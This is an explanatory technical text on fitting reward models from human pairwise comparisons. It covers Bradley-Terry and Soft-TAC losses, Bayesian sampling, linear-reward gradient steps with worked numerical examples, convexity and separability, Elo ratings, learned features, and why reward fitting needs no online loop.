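The answers make a penalty of 0 unlikely but leave real doubt between 0.5 and 1. A single estimate would hide that doubt. The posterior also doesn't depend on a learning rate or on the order of the answers.

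When the reward function has many parameters, the algorithm can't list every candidate, so it draws a sample. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts from a uniform prior and uses a version of the Metropolis algorithm. The basic Metropolis algorithm proposes a small random change to the parameters and accepts it if the posterior probability rises. If the probability would fall to a third of its current value, for example, the algorithm accepts the change one time in three. Over a long run, it visits each region of candidates in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

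None of this requires new behaviour or new answers. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) calculated feature totals for each stored trajectory in advance, so checking each proposal took little computation. It ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth step of the rest, leaving 9,750 candidate reward functions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such a sample to choose the next question by information gain.

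The Bayesian and gradient methods are closely related. *Residual Reward Models* starts with a Gaussian prior centred on a hand-written reward, so the most probable reward function minimises the preference loss plus a squared penalty for departing from that reward. Similarly, a Gaussian prior centred on zero for the parameters gives L2 regularisation. Sampling the full posterior of a large neural network takes a lot of computation, so people often use a small ensemble instead.

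### Other ways to score a prediction

Some researchers keep the cross-entropy loss but replace the return in the formula, for example with a term based on *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites evidence that differences in regret predict people's choices better than differences in summed reward. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that regret depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown.

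*Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robot videos, predicts a preference without scoring each video separately. Its network takes in both videos together, so it can compare their details directly. On unfamiliar test data, this raised a measure of how well the model ranked trajectories to 0.655, from 0.325 with the Bradley-Terry loss. But a prediction about a pair doesn't provide a reward for each video on its own, so the model also learns to estimate task progress frame by frame.

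Muslimani and colleagues change the loss itself. Their starting point is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which, if there are no ties, is the share of pairs that a reward function ranks as the person did minus the share that it ranks the other way. This number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they use a smooth version called Soft-TAC. In their experiments, the loss for one pair is

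1 − tanh(R(preferred) − R(rejected)),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the average probability of the answers, with every difference in return doubled. Cross-entropy maximises the average logarithm of the probability. The two losses therefore treat surprising answers very differently, as the factors that multiply the gradient difference show.

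| Preferred return minus rejected return | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Soft-TAC almost ignores answers that strongly contradict the current reward function. This helps if those answers are mistakes, but it slows learning if the reward function is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that mislabelled pairs don't change the best reward function under Soft-TAC if every label is more likely to be right than wrong and some reward function fits all the correct labels. The proof applies in the limit where the smooth curve becomes a sudden jump, but the experiments used the smooth curve.

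The paper illustrates the difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy with five comparisons, one of them mislabelled, and a single weight to learn. Soft-TAC raised the weight to about 2.3, while cross-entropy raised it only slightly. For these five answers, cross-entropy is lowest at a weight of about 0.5, which still ranks all the items correctly. The smaller weight also makes the predictions less confident, which seems reasonable when one answer in five contradicts the rest.

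The researchers then trained agents on rewards fitted with each loss. The last column of the table gives the results for each environment's own reward function.

| Task and measure | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
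| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 277.7 s | 270.7 s | 276.0 s |

The difference between the two losses was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator, though it came close in Reacher (p = 0.055). On the other three tasks, both losses led to much worse performance than the environment's own reward, so the choice of loss was not the main obstacle.

The racing result also came from a narrow test, in which the algorithm learned only the weight on progress along the track and the rest of the reward stayed fixed. Cross-entropy learned a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC learned 7.0, compared with the simulator's default of 1.0. A higher weight tends to produce faster driving, so lap times favour Soft-TAC whether or not the labels support 7.0 better than 0.5.

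## What does the update become when the reward is linear?

A reward function is *linear* if the return is a weighted sum of measured properties of the trajectory. Researchers list the properties in a *feature vector* φ(τ). With the weight vector w, the return is

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

The reward for the robot in the room already has this form. Its features are whether the robot reaches the far wall, the number of steps, and the number of steps near the vase, with weights 5, −0.1 and −1. The direct route has the feature vector (1, 20, 4), so its return is −1, as before.

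### The step on the weights

Raising one weight by 1 raises the return by the size of that feature, so the gradient of R(τ) with respect to w is simply φ(τ). Let Δ be the *feature difference*, which is the preferred trajectory's feature vector minus the other's. The difference in returns is then w·Δ, and the difference between the gradients is Δ. Putting both into the general gradient step gives

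w ← w + α(1 − σ(w·Δ))Δ.

Each answer moves the weights along its own Δ, by a distance that depends partly on the surprise factor 1 − σ(w·Δ). Once the algorithm has calculated Δ, it no longer needs the two clips, so a dataset of 700 answers about four features reduces to 2,800 numbers.

If a feature adds up over time, such as the number of steps near the vase, its weight also gives a reward for each step, which policy training usually needs. A feature such as the closest approach to the vase doesn't add up this way, so its weight only helps score whole trajectories.

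This fit is *logistic regression*, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers x as σ(w·x + b). Here x is the feature difference, and the outcome is whether the person prefers the first trajectory. The intercept b is left out because swapping the two trajectories should turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, which holds for every pair only if b is 0.

An intercept b would represent a habit of favouring one position. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes such an effect in taste tests, where judges may favour whichever sample comes first. Home advantage in sport has the same form. Researchers who suspect that raters favour the left-hand clip can put b back, as long as they calculate the feature difference as left minus right.

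### Three answers worked through

Suppose a robot's trajectories have two features, progress in metres and time near an obstacle in seconds. A person compares three pairs and prefers B = (3, 1) to A = (4, 3), C = (5, 1) to D = (2, 1), and F = (4, 2) to E = (6, 3). The weights start at (0, 0) and the learning rate α is 0.5.

| Answer | Δ | w·Δ before the step | 1 − σ(w·Δ) | Weights after the step |
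|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | (−1, −2) | 0 | 0.50 | (−0.25, −0.50) |
| C over D | (3, 0) | −0.75 | 0.68 | (0.77, −0.50) |
| F over E | (−2, −1) | −1.04 | 0.74 | (0.03, −0.87) |

For the first answer, the step is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1, −2) = (−0.25, −0.50). B made less progress than A and spent less time near the obstacle, so the step lowers both weights. More progress now reduces a trajectory's reward.

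The second answer corrects this, because C and D spent the same time near the obstacle and differ only in progress. The step is 0.5 × 0.68 × (3, 0), or about (1.02, 0). It overcorrects, and the weights now rank E above F, although they ranked F above E after the first answer.

The third step is 0.5 × 0.74 × (−2, −1), or about (−0.74, −0.37), and it puts F back above E. With the final weights, the preferred trajectory in each of the three pairs has the higher return. The model assigns a probability of 0.85 to B over A, 0.69 to F over E, and only 0.52 to C over D.

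### Half of weight space

With two features, each weight vector w is a point in a plane. The points where w·Δ = 0 form a line through the origin, perpendicular to Δ. On one side of this line, w·Δ is positive, so the preferred trajectory has the higher return. Each step moves w toward that side. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, which still divides the space in half.

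*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a robot on a small grid that contains a rug. Both trajectories reach the goal, but only one crosses the rug. If the person prefers the one that avoids the rug, the answer rules out the half of weight space in which crossing the rug is good.

In the worked example, the three answers require the following:

- B over A requires w₁ + 2w₂ < 0.
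- C over D requires w₁ > 0.
- F over E requires 2w₁ + w₂ < 0.

The first answer is consistent with half of all weight directions, the first two with 18%, and all three with 7%. Every weight vector in the remaining wedge rewards progress and penalises a second near the obstacle by more than it rewards two metres of progress. At the final weights of (0.03, −0.87), the penalty for a second near the obstacle cancels the reward for about 29 metres of progress. That figure depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the order of the answers as well as on the person's preferences.

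These hard boundaries assume the person never makes a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, weights on the wrong side of a line become less likely but remain possible. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses the same geometry to choose questions by volume removal.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

With a linear reward, the loss is *convex*, meaning that it never curves downwards along any straight line through weight space. Gradient steps therefore can't get stuck, as they can with a neural network, at a point where the loss is lower than at every nearby point but higher than at some point farther away.

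The proof is short. One answer contributes the loss

L(w) = −log σ(w·Δ) = log(1 + e^(−w·Δ)).

Move from w a distance t in any direction v. The slope of the loss with respect to t is −(1 − σ(w·Δ))(v·Δ). The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the second derivative, which measures the curvature, is

σ(w·Δ)(1 − σ(w·Δ))(v·Δ)².

The first two factors lie between 0 and 1, and the third is a square, so the curvature is never negative. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the loss for the whole dataset is convex too. Adding an L2 penalty, which is also convex, keeps it convex.

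The loss can have zero curvature in a direction along which the trajectories in each pair don't differ. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) covers the version of the model with a separate score for each item. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction.

A convex loss is at its lowest wherever its gradient is zero. Whether gradient descent reaches such a point depends on the step size. If the algorithm adds up the gradients from all the answers before each step, a learning rate below 2/K makes the loss fall at every step, where K is the largest possible curvature. Since σ(1 − σ) is at most ¼, any learning rate below 8 divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the feature differences is low enough. For the three answers above, that limit is 8/19, or about 0.42.

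Larger steps often work, but not always. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and Cao, 2024) constructs datasets on which gradient descent cycles around the minimum without reaching it. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025) shows that cycles can occur even if every example has the same length, although its counterexamples use extremely skewed data.

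In the worked example, the algorithm updates the weights after each answer. If the answers conflict, a constant learning rate generally keeps the weights moving around the minimum, because different answers move them in different directions. A learning rate that shrinks gradually, such as 0.5/k on pass k, lets them settle. With suitable step sizes, repeated passes bring the loss to its minimum for any starting weights and any order of answers.

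A single pass doesn't guarantee this. With the three answers in reverse order, the weights end at (0.45, −0.81), which still rank E slightly above F.

### Answers that agree too well

The three answers are *separable*, meaning that some weight vector gets all of them right. Scaling up such a vector always lowers the loss, as with a neural network that has no penalty, so no weights give the lowest loss.

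| Weights | Total loss | Probability of C over D |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −1) | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| (1, −5) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| (2, −10) | 0.005 | 0.998 |

In the worked example, a second pass changes the weights to (0.14, −1.33), and a third to (0.22, −1.67). Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights grow without limit at any constant learning rate. If the learning rate is small enough, the loss approaches zero from any starting point, even if the order of the answers changes between passes.

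The direction of the weights does converge, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that its limit is the *maximum-margin* direction. For weights of a given length, this direction makes the smallest w·Δ in the dataset as large as possible. In the example, it is the direction of (1, −5), where a second near the obstacle offsets five metres of progress. The error in direction shrinks very slowly, like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

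Unlimited growth is a problem even though the ranking stays correct. After only three answers, the model would assign a probability close to 1 to the higher-return trajectory in every pair whose returns differ. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) also points out that the error in the estimated scores can become infinite unless something limits the size of those scores.

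One remedy is to limit the length of the weight vector. With a maximum length of 1, the best weights for the three answers are about (0.22, −0.98). Another is to add an L2 penalty to the total loss. A penalty of 0.05 times the squared length gives weights of about (0.54, −2.40). Both sets of weights rank all three pairs correctly.

Both remedies depend on the units of the features. If the researcher measures progress in centimetres instead of metres, the same reward needs a progress weight 100 times smaller, and the penalty hardly affects that weight. Putting the features on comparable scales first avoids this problem.

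A limit on the length of w also affects the predicted reliability of the person's answers. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) limits the length to 1 because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the person's true preferences unchanged. But this scaling does change the predicted chance of a mistake. If no feature vector is longer than 1, w·Δ can't exceed 2, so the model can't give any answer a probability above 88%.

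*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, with a limit in place, the error in the fitted weights is bounded in the directions that the answers test. For d features and n answers, the bound is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many answers, and keeping it the same with twice as many features takes about twice as many. The result assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

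### What a contradictory answer does

Suppose the person sees A and B again and this time prefers A. No weight vector can now predict all four answers correctly. Large weights in any direction would make the model assign a very low probability to at least one of the answers, so the best-fitting weights are finite, at about (0.32, −0.44).

These weights have the lowest loss, but they rank E above F, which contradicts the person's answer. This happens because the feature difference for B over A equals the one for C over D plus twice the one for F over E. Weights that give a high probability to C over D and to F over E must therefore give an even higher one to B over A, and half of the answers about A and B now contradict that. The total loss is 2.59 at the best-fitting weights and 3.06 at the weights from the single pass, (0.03, −0.87), although the single-pass weights get three of the four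 answers right and the best-fitting weights get only two.

A contradiction doesn't always keep the weights finite. Without the comparison of E and F, the weights could grow for ever in the direction (2, −1), which gives A and B equal returns and makes C over D more and more certain. Butler and Whelan distinguish three cases:

- In *complete separation*, some weights get every answer strictly right.
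- In *quasi-complete separation*, some weights get at least one answer strictly right and leave the other pairs tied or correctly ordered.
- In *overlap*, neither is possible, and finite best-fitting values exist.

Their analysis concerns sports teams with one score each. Such data overlap unless the teams can be divided into two groups so that one group won every game between them. In a large preference dataset with only a few features, human mistakes will usually produce overlap. With many features and few answers, a limit or penalty is safer.

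### The perceptron

The *perceptron*, a learning rule from the 1950s, changes the weights only after a mistake. For comparisons, it adds Δ to w if w·Δ is zero or negative, and otherwise leaves w unchanged.

The linear step becomes the perceptron step if the judge never makes mistakes. Jeon and colleagues use a number β to describe how reliably a person chooses the better option, so the probability of the answer becomes σ(βw·Δ). As β grows, the surprise factor 1 − σ(βw·Δ) approaches 1 when the weights rank the pair wrongly and 0 when they rank it correctly. Tyurin (2024) points out in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* that the loss has a matching limit. As β grows, log(1 + e^(−βw·Δ)) divided by β approaches −w·Δ for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 for a correctly ranked one. The slope of this limiting function gives the perceptron step.

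In the worked example, the perceptron starts with weights of (0, 0) and changes them to (−1, −2), (2, −2), (0, −3), (3, −3) and finally (1, −4). It makes these five corrections in two passes, then stops because the weights rank every pair correctly. A classic theorem guarantees that it needs at most 26 corrections for these pairs. If the contradictory answer were added, it would keep correcting the weights forever.

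A very large learning rate has a similar effect to having a judge who never makes mistakes, because it makes the weights so large that σ is almost always 0 or 1. When Tyurin trained linear classifiers on 5,000 images, those trained with larger learning rates classified every image correctly sooner, even though their loss was higher during training. So the loss is a poor measure of how close the weights are to ranking every pair correctly.

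*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) used the perceptron step to learn from users' improvements to search results. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) adapted it to learn from improved robot trajectories.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the linear update with one feature per player, whose weight is that player's rating. In each game, Δ is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everyone else, so the winner gains α(1 − σ(w·Δ)) points and the loser loses the same number.

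In chess, the step size is called the K-factor, and ratings are scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. With a K-factor of 20, a player gains 10 points for beating an equal opponent and about 18 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

An Elo system normally uses each game once, in the order of play, so it works like a single pass through the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes measuring the uncertainty in AI models' Elo ratings by recalculating them on 1,000 random resamples of the games. When the full record is available, it recommends fitting the Bradley-Terry model rather than using Elo, since the fit uses all the games at once.

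*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves that with a constant step size, Elo ratings are in general slightly biased, even after very many games. A smaller step size reduces the bias, and averaging the ratings over time gives a good estimate of the players' true strengths. A player's predicted share of wins, averaged over the usual opponents, is unbiased. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) gives a similar guarantee even if an adversary chooses the results, provided that the player appears often enough and the ratings don't grow too quickly.

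Forgetting old results is useful in chess ratings because players improve and decline. A preference dataset normally represents one fixed set of preferences, so the last answer should not have more influence than the first, and repeated passes make better use of the data.

### Where the features come from

All of these results take the features as given. If a person cares about something that no feature measures, the weights can't represent it, however many comparisons the person answers. Early robotics researchers mostly wrote the features by hand. For a simulated car, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* used four features: staying in lane, keeping to a set speed, pointing along the road, and avoiding the other car.

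With those four features alone, the fitted rewards led to almost identical driving for 14 of the 15 participants. The other participant had often chosen trajectories in which the car drove backwards. The researchers then added a fifth feature, calculated by a small neural network, and trained it on the same answers. Each participant's network had about 600 parameters and only 70 training answers, with another 30 held out to choose the best networks. On 75 other pairs, the extra feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for every participant except one, even though so few training answers seemed likely to cause overfitting. The exception was the person whose answers the four original features already predicted best.

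Learning a feature makes the loss non-convex, so the starting point matters again. The researchers trained each network 40 times from random starting values and kept the five that did best on the held-out answers. The network's inputs included the distance between the cars but not which one was in front, so it gave the same reward for being just ahead of the other car as for being just behind it. For one participant, adding that missing input revealed a preference for being in front.

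In another approach, *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people watched three trajectories and picked the two most similar. A network learned to give similar trajectories similar lists of numbers, which served as features for learning rewards. The idea is that two people can disagree about whether a robot should carry a mug close to a laptop but agree that the distance matters, so the same features can serve many users and tasks.

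In simulations with 1,000 similarity answers, these features predicted preferences better than features learned in several other ways. Features trained on preference answers often did worse than those from an untrained random network, perhaps because they captured properties that only happened to coincide with the preferred trajectories. In a study with ten users, each of whom gave 100 similarity answers, the learned features were about twice as good as random ones at recovering the two properties that mattered. They also helped predict the preferences of a user whose similarity answers were not in the training data.

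The gain in predicting preferences was much smaller than in the simulations. Some participants found it hard to judge three-dimensional motion on a flat screen or to weigh the two properties against each other. The researchers had told participants which properties to consider, so the study doesn't show that the method can discover what people care about when they aren't prompted. The rewards built on these features were themselves neural networks, so the convexity proof doesn't apply to them.

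For language models, Zhu and colleagues explain, the features are usually the numbers that feed a trained model's last layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, fitting a new last layer is the linear problem described above, with thousands of features instead of two. The developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, let the other layers change during reward training too. This lets the features adapt to the comparisons, but the problem is no longer convex.

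## Why does fitting the reward need no online loop?

Each gradient step uses trajectories and answers that are already on file, so the robot doesn't have to act again and the person doesn't have to answer again. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The person chose between two trajectories on a screen, so the probability of the answer involves only those two.
2. For a given pair, the answer depends on the two trajectories and the person's preferences, not on the robot's current policy or the current estimate of the reward.
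3. The loss is therefore a sum over stored pairs, which makes fitting the reward ordinary supervised learning.
4. An algorithm can use earlier answers to choose the next pair without changing the formula for the loss.

### Two options or a trillion

Jeon and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, the *choice set*. They assume that people are more likely to choose options with higher returns. In its simplest form, their model is

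P(chosen option) = e^(R(chosen)) / (sum of e^(R(option)) over the choice set).

In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories that the person watched, so the sum over that set has two terms and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. A program can calculate both terms by adding up rewards along the recorded steps.

A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated. If a robot has four possible actions at each step, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of 20 actions. The sum has a term for each of them, so computing it term by term at every gradient step is impractical.

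The gradient has the same problem. With a linear reward, the gradient of the log probability for any choice set is

φ(chosen) − average of φ over the choice set,

where the average weights each option by its probability under the current reward. If a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ and the model gave that answer a probability of p, the average is pφ(τ₁) + (1 − p)φ(τ₂). Subtracting this from φ(τ₁) leaves (1 − p)Δ, the familiar step for a comparison.

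In the room with the vase, the direct route has four steps near the vase and the detour has none. With the vase penalty at 0, the model gives the direct route a probability of 0.73, so the average number of steps near the vase is about 2.9. After one gradient step, the probability falls to 0.46, and a single multiplication, 4 × 0.46, gives the new average of about 1.8.

With demonstrations, the average also changes with every step, but the trajectories that are likely under the new reward may not be in the stored data. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) therefore generate a fresh set of trajectories under the current reward before each update. They subtract the average features of this set from those of the demonstrations, use the difference to update the weights, and repeat. A program can also reweight one fixed sample, but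 this becomes inaccurate if few trajectories in the sample score well under the current reward.

With 66 comparisons of Atari play, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* generated 100,000 candidate reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inference from demonstrations has to find the best behaviour under each candidate, which took more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics processor for a single candidate. Some of the speed came from freezing all but the last layer of the network, which let the researchers calculate the feature totals in advance. Otherwise, they would have had to run the recorded trajectories through the whole network for every candidate, but they still would not have needed reinforcement learning.

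### When the options are a guess

With a demonstration, the program also has to guess which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

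An experiment tested a similar mistake on a simulated grid with lava and a goal square. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward and behaved worse. In extreme cases, such a mistake can lead a robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

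Many wrong guesses about the choice set do no harm. In experiments with randomly drawn choice sets, the median loss of return was zero for all five kinds of mistake tested. Pairwise comparisons require no guess, because the program selects both clips and records them. The rater can still misjudge a clip by overlooking something in it, but the recorded choice set is still correct.

### Answers that outlive the policy

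Suppose a person says the 30-step detour is better than the direct route, and the robot then learns a much better route than either. The old answer is still true and useful. The robot's policy affects which clips can be compared, but it shouldn't affect which of two given clips the person prefers.

Some other kinds of feedback can't be interpreted without knowing what the person expected at the time. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A slow crossing might earn praise while the robot still keeps falling over, but criticism a month later, when the person expects more. In a comparison, the person judges one clip against the other instead of against an expectation.

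If each answer depends only on its own pair and the person's preferences, the loss has a separate term for each pair. Christiano and colleagues describe this part of their method as supervised learning. Changing the reward model's parameters changes its predictions but not the training examples. Policy training usually requires collecting new trajectories, because changing the policy's parameters changes the trajectories it produces.

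Jeon and colleagues show that the same loss can combine several kinds of feedback. Demonstrations can be added to a preference dataset as extra terms in the loss, but fitting those terms requires planning or sampling, which comparisons alone do not.

### A push in the middle of a task

Physical corrections depend much more closely on what the robot is doing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, consider a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. The arm plans the best trajectory under its current weights and starts to follow it. The person pushes the arm down. The program spreads the effect of the push smoothly along the planned trajectory to estimate what the person wanted. It then changes the weights,

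w ← w + α(φ(corrected) − φ(planned)),

makes a new plan and carries on. If one feature is the mug's height added up along the trajectory, and the push reduces it from 40 to 25, the weight on height falls by 15α.

This update has no surprise factor. In principle, the person chose from every push they could have made, so an exact update would require another long sum. If the planned trajectory is assumed to be close to the best one under the current weights, φ(planned) can approximate the average over the choice set.

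The data therefore come from a loop. With different weights, the robot would have followed a different plan, and the person might have pushed it somewhere else or not at all. Jeon and colleagues note that an improved trajectory is essentially a comparison with the original, so a program could still store the planned and corrected trajectories and fit a reward to them later. But Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to finish its current task properly, so it had to learn immediately. In their user study, people spent less time and effort correcting this robot than one that returned to its original plan after each push.

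Some papers, including the one by Bobu and colleagues, print this update with a minus sign. This is correct if w·φ is a cost, which the robot tries to keep low. In the mug example, the weight on height would then rise by 15α, making height more costly. Whether a paper says "reward" or "cost" isn't always a reliable guide to the sign, because Bobu and colleagues call w·φ a reward. Bajcsy and colleagues derive their update for a reward but measure performance in their experiment with a cost.

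### Using earlier answers to choose the next pair

If an algorithm uses earlier answers to pick each question, the probability of the whole record has two factors per question:

P(question | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer | question, w).

The first factor doesn't contain w, because the algorithm has no information about the person's preferences beyond the record. The factor is therefore the same for every candidate weight vector and doesn't affect the gradient or the posterior. That leaves the same product of Bradley-Terry probabilities as for a list of questions written in advance.

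This would no longer hold if the person picked the questions. Someone who keeps asking to compare clips near the vase probably cares about the vase, so their choice of question would be evidence about w. Jeon and colleagues make a similar point about people who can choose between kinds of feedback. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, the robot can also learn something about the reward from that choice.

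*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed set of items with one score each, the posterior converges to the true scores even when earlier answers determine the next pair. The proof requires every pair to keep a minimum share of the comparisons, which an algorithm can ensure by occasionally picking a pair at random. For a linear reward, the comparisons would instead have to keep testing every direction in weight space.

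Choosing questions this way can still bias an estimate, even though the likelihood is correct for each possible record. Suppose two clips are equally good, and a program asks about them a second time only if the person chose the left clip the first time. Half the time, the person chooses the right clip first, and the left clip's share of wins is 0. The share is 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 the remaining quarter. Its average is therefore 0.375, below the true probability of 0.5.

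A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual intervals for Bradley-Terry scores rely on the estimates following a bell curve in large samples, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, show that this can fail when a program favours options that have done well so far. They correct for it by giving each observation the weight

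√(reference probability / probability with which the program chose this option).

With two options and a reference probability of 0.5, an observation that the program had a 90% chance of collecting gets a weight of 0.75, and one with a 10% chance gets 2.24. In a simulation with two equally good options and 1,000 rounds, the weighted estimate followed a bell curve much more closely than the ordinary one. The weighted intervals are provably valid in large samples, including for logistic regression. However, the method needs random choices with known probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to an algorithm that always asks the highest-scoring question.

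Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. According to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), David MacKay dismissed the problem in 1992 by appealing to the likelihood principle, which says that, for a given statistical model, the likelihood contains all the evidence, however the researcher obtained the data. The principle is controversial, and using it here assumes the model is right. MacKay's own paper, *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, acknowledges that its selection rules depend on a similar assumption, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

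The assumption is strong for a reward with a few hand-written features. Suppose a person strongly dislikes the first second a robot spends near the vase but hardly minds the tenth. No single weight per second is right, and the best-fitting weight depends on whether the algorithm selected mostly short or long visits for comparison. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias from choosing data in this way can hurt simple models such as linear regression but can help large neural networks, where it works like regularisation.

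Choosing comparisons adaptively can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is, according to a warning from educational testing that Jayasinghe and colleagues cite. Holding out some randomly drawn pairs gives a fairer test of the fitted reward.

### Four meanings of "online"

Researchers use "online" for at least four kinds of repetition.

| Loop | What repeats | Does fitting a reward to comparisons need it? |
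|---|---|---|
| Acting in the environment | The robot or a simulator runs the current policy and records new trajectories | No |
| Planning inside each update | The program searches for or samples trajectories that suit the current reward | No |
| Choosing queries one by one | The program uses earlier answers to pick the next pair | No, but it can reduce the number of answers needed |
| Passes over stored data | The program goes through the same answers again | Usually |

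Comparisons remove the first two loops from reward estimation. The third is optional and, with a fixed pool of pairs, involves no new behaviour. Fitting still takes repeated passes over the stored file because no simple formula gives the best-fitting weights, but these passes need only a computer.

The labels "online" and "offline" in papers don't always distinguish these loops. Bobu and colleagues call their method for demonstrations "offline" because the person gives all the demonstrations before the robot starts work, but each update still needs newly sampled trajectories. Some researchers use "online gradient descent" for any method that updates the weights after each example, even if all the examples were collected beforehand.

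### The three processes of 2017

The best-known method seems to contradict all this, because Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

- The policy acted in the environment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updated it to raise its predicted reward.
- A program selected pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sent them to a person.
- Another program fitted the reward networks to all the comparisons collected so far.

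New trajectories went to the program that selected pairs, the person's answers went to the program that fitted the reward, and the updated reward went back to the policy.

The loop affects the reward only through the choice of pairs. The database does not record which policy produced each segment. If the researchers had saved the final database, stopped the robot and fitted new reward networks a year later, they would have minimized the same loss. The new networks might have differed slightly because of their random starting values, as can happen with any neural network.

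Taking pairs from the latest behaviour was therefore a design choice. The program drew candidates from recent trajectories and used the networks' disagreement to choose among them. In one experiment, the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training. They could still fit a reward in the same way, but the policies trained on it sometimes behaved badly.

The loop also made policy training harder because the reward kept changing while the policy was learning to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. On the robot tasks, they also adjusted a setting that encourages the policy to keep exploring. If the reward function is finished before policy training starts, policy training is a standard reinforcement-learning problem.

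### When the person's answers change

The basic loss, like Zhang and colleagues' confidence intervals, assumes that the probability of an answer doesn't depend on when the person gives it or what they saw before. Random mistakes don't violate this assumption. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the answers with coin tosses and found little effect on the ranking. Systematic changes in the person's judgement are more serious.

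*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a study of learning from pushes, notes that what people want can change from task to task and even from day to day. Suppose a person values the detour 3 points above the direct route in the first week and the two routes equally in the second. They would choose the detour about 95% of the time in the first week and 50% in the second. With equal numbers of answers from both weeks, the fitted difference is about 1 point, which was not true in either week. With more answers from the first week, the difference would be larger, so the fitted reward depends partly on how many answers come from each week.

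An online loop makes it harder to detect changes in a person's standards, because later clips tend to show a more skilled robot. With a fixed set of recordings, researchers can show the pairs in random order, so that early and late answers cover similar behaviour.

Answers can also depend on earlier questions. A near miss may look acceptable right after a crash, or a person may repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. In the Bayesian example with three possible vase penalties, two answers favoring the detour reduced the probability of a zero penalty from 0.33 to 0.05. If the person gave the second answer only because they remembered the first, it adds no information, and the probability should be 0.14.

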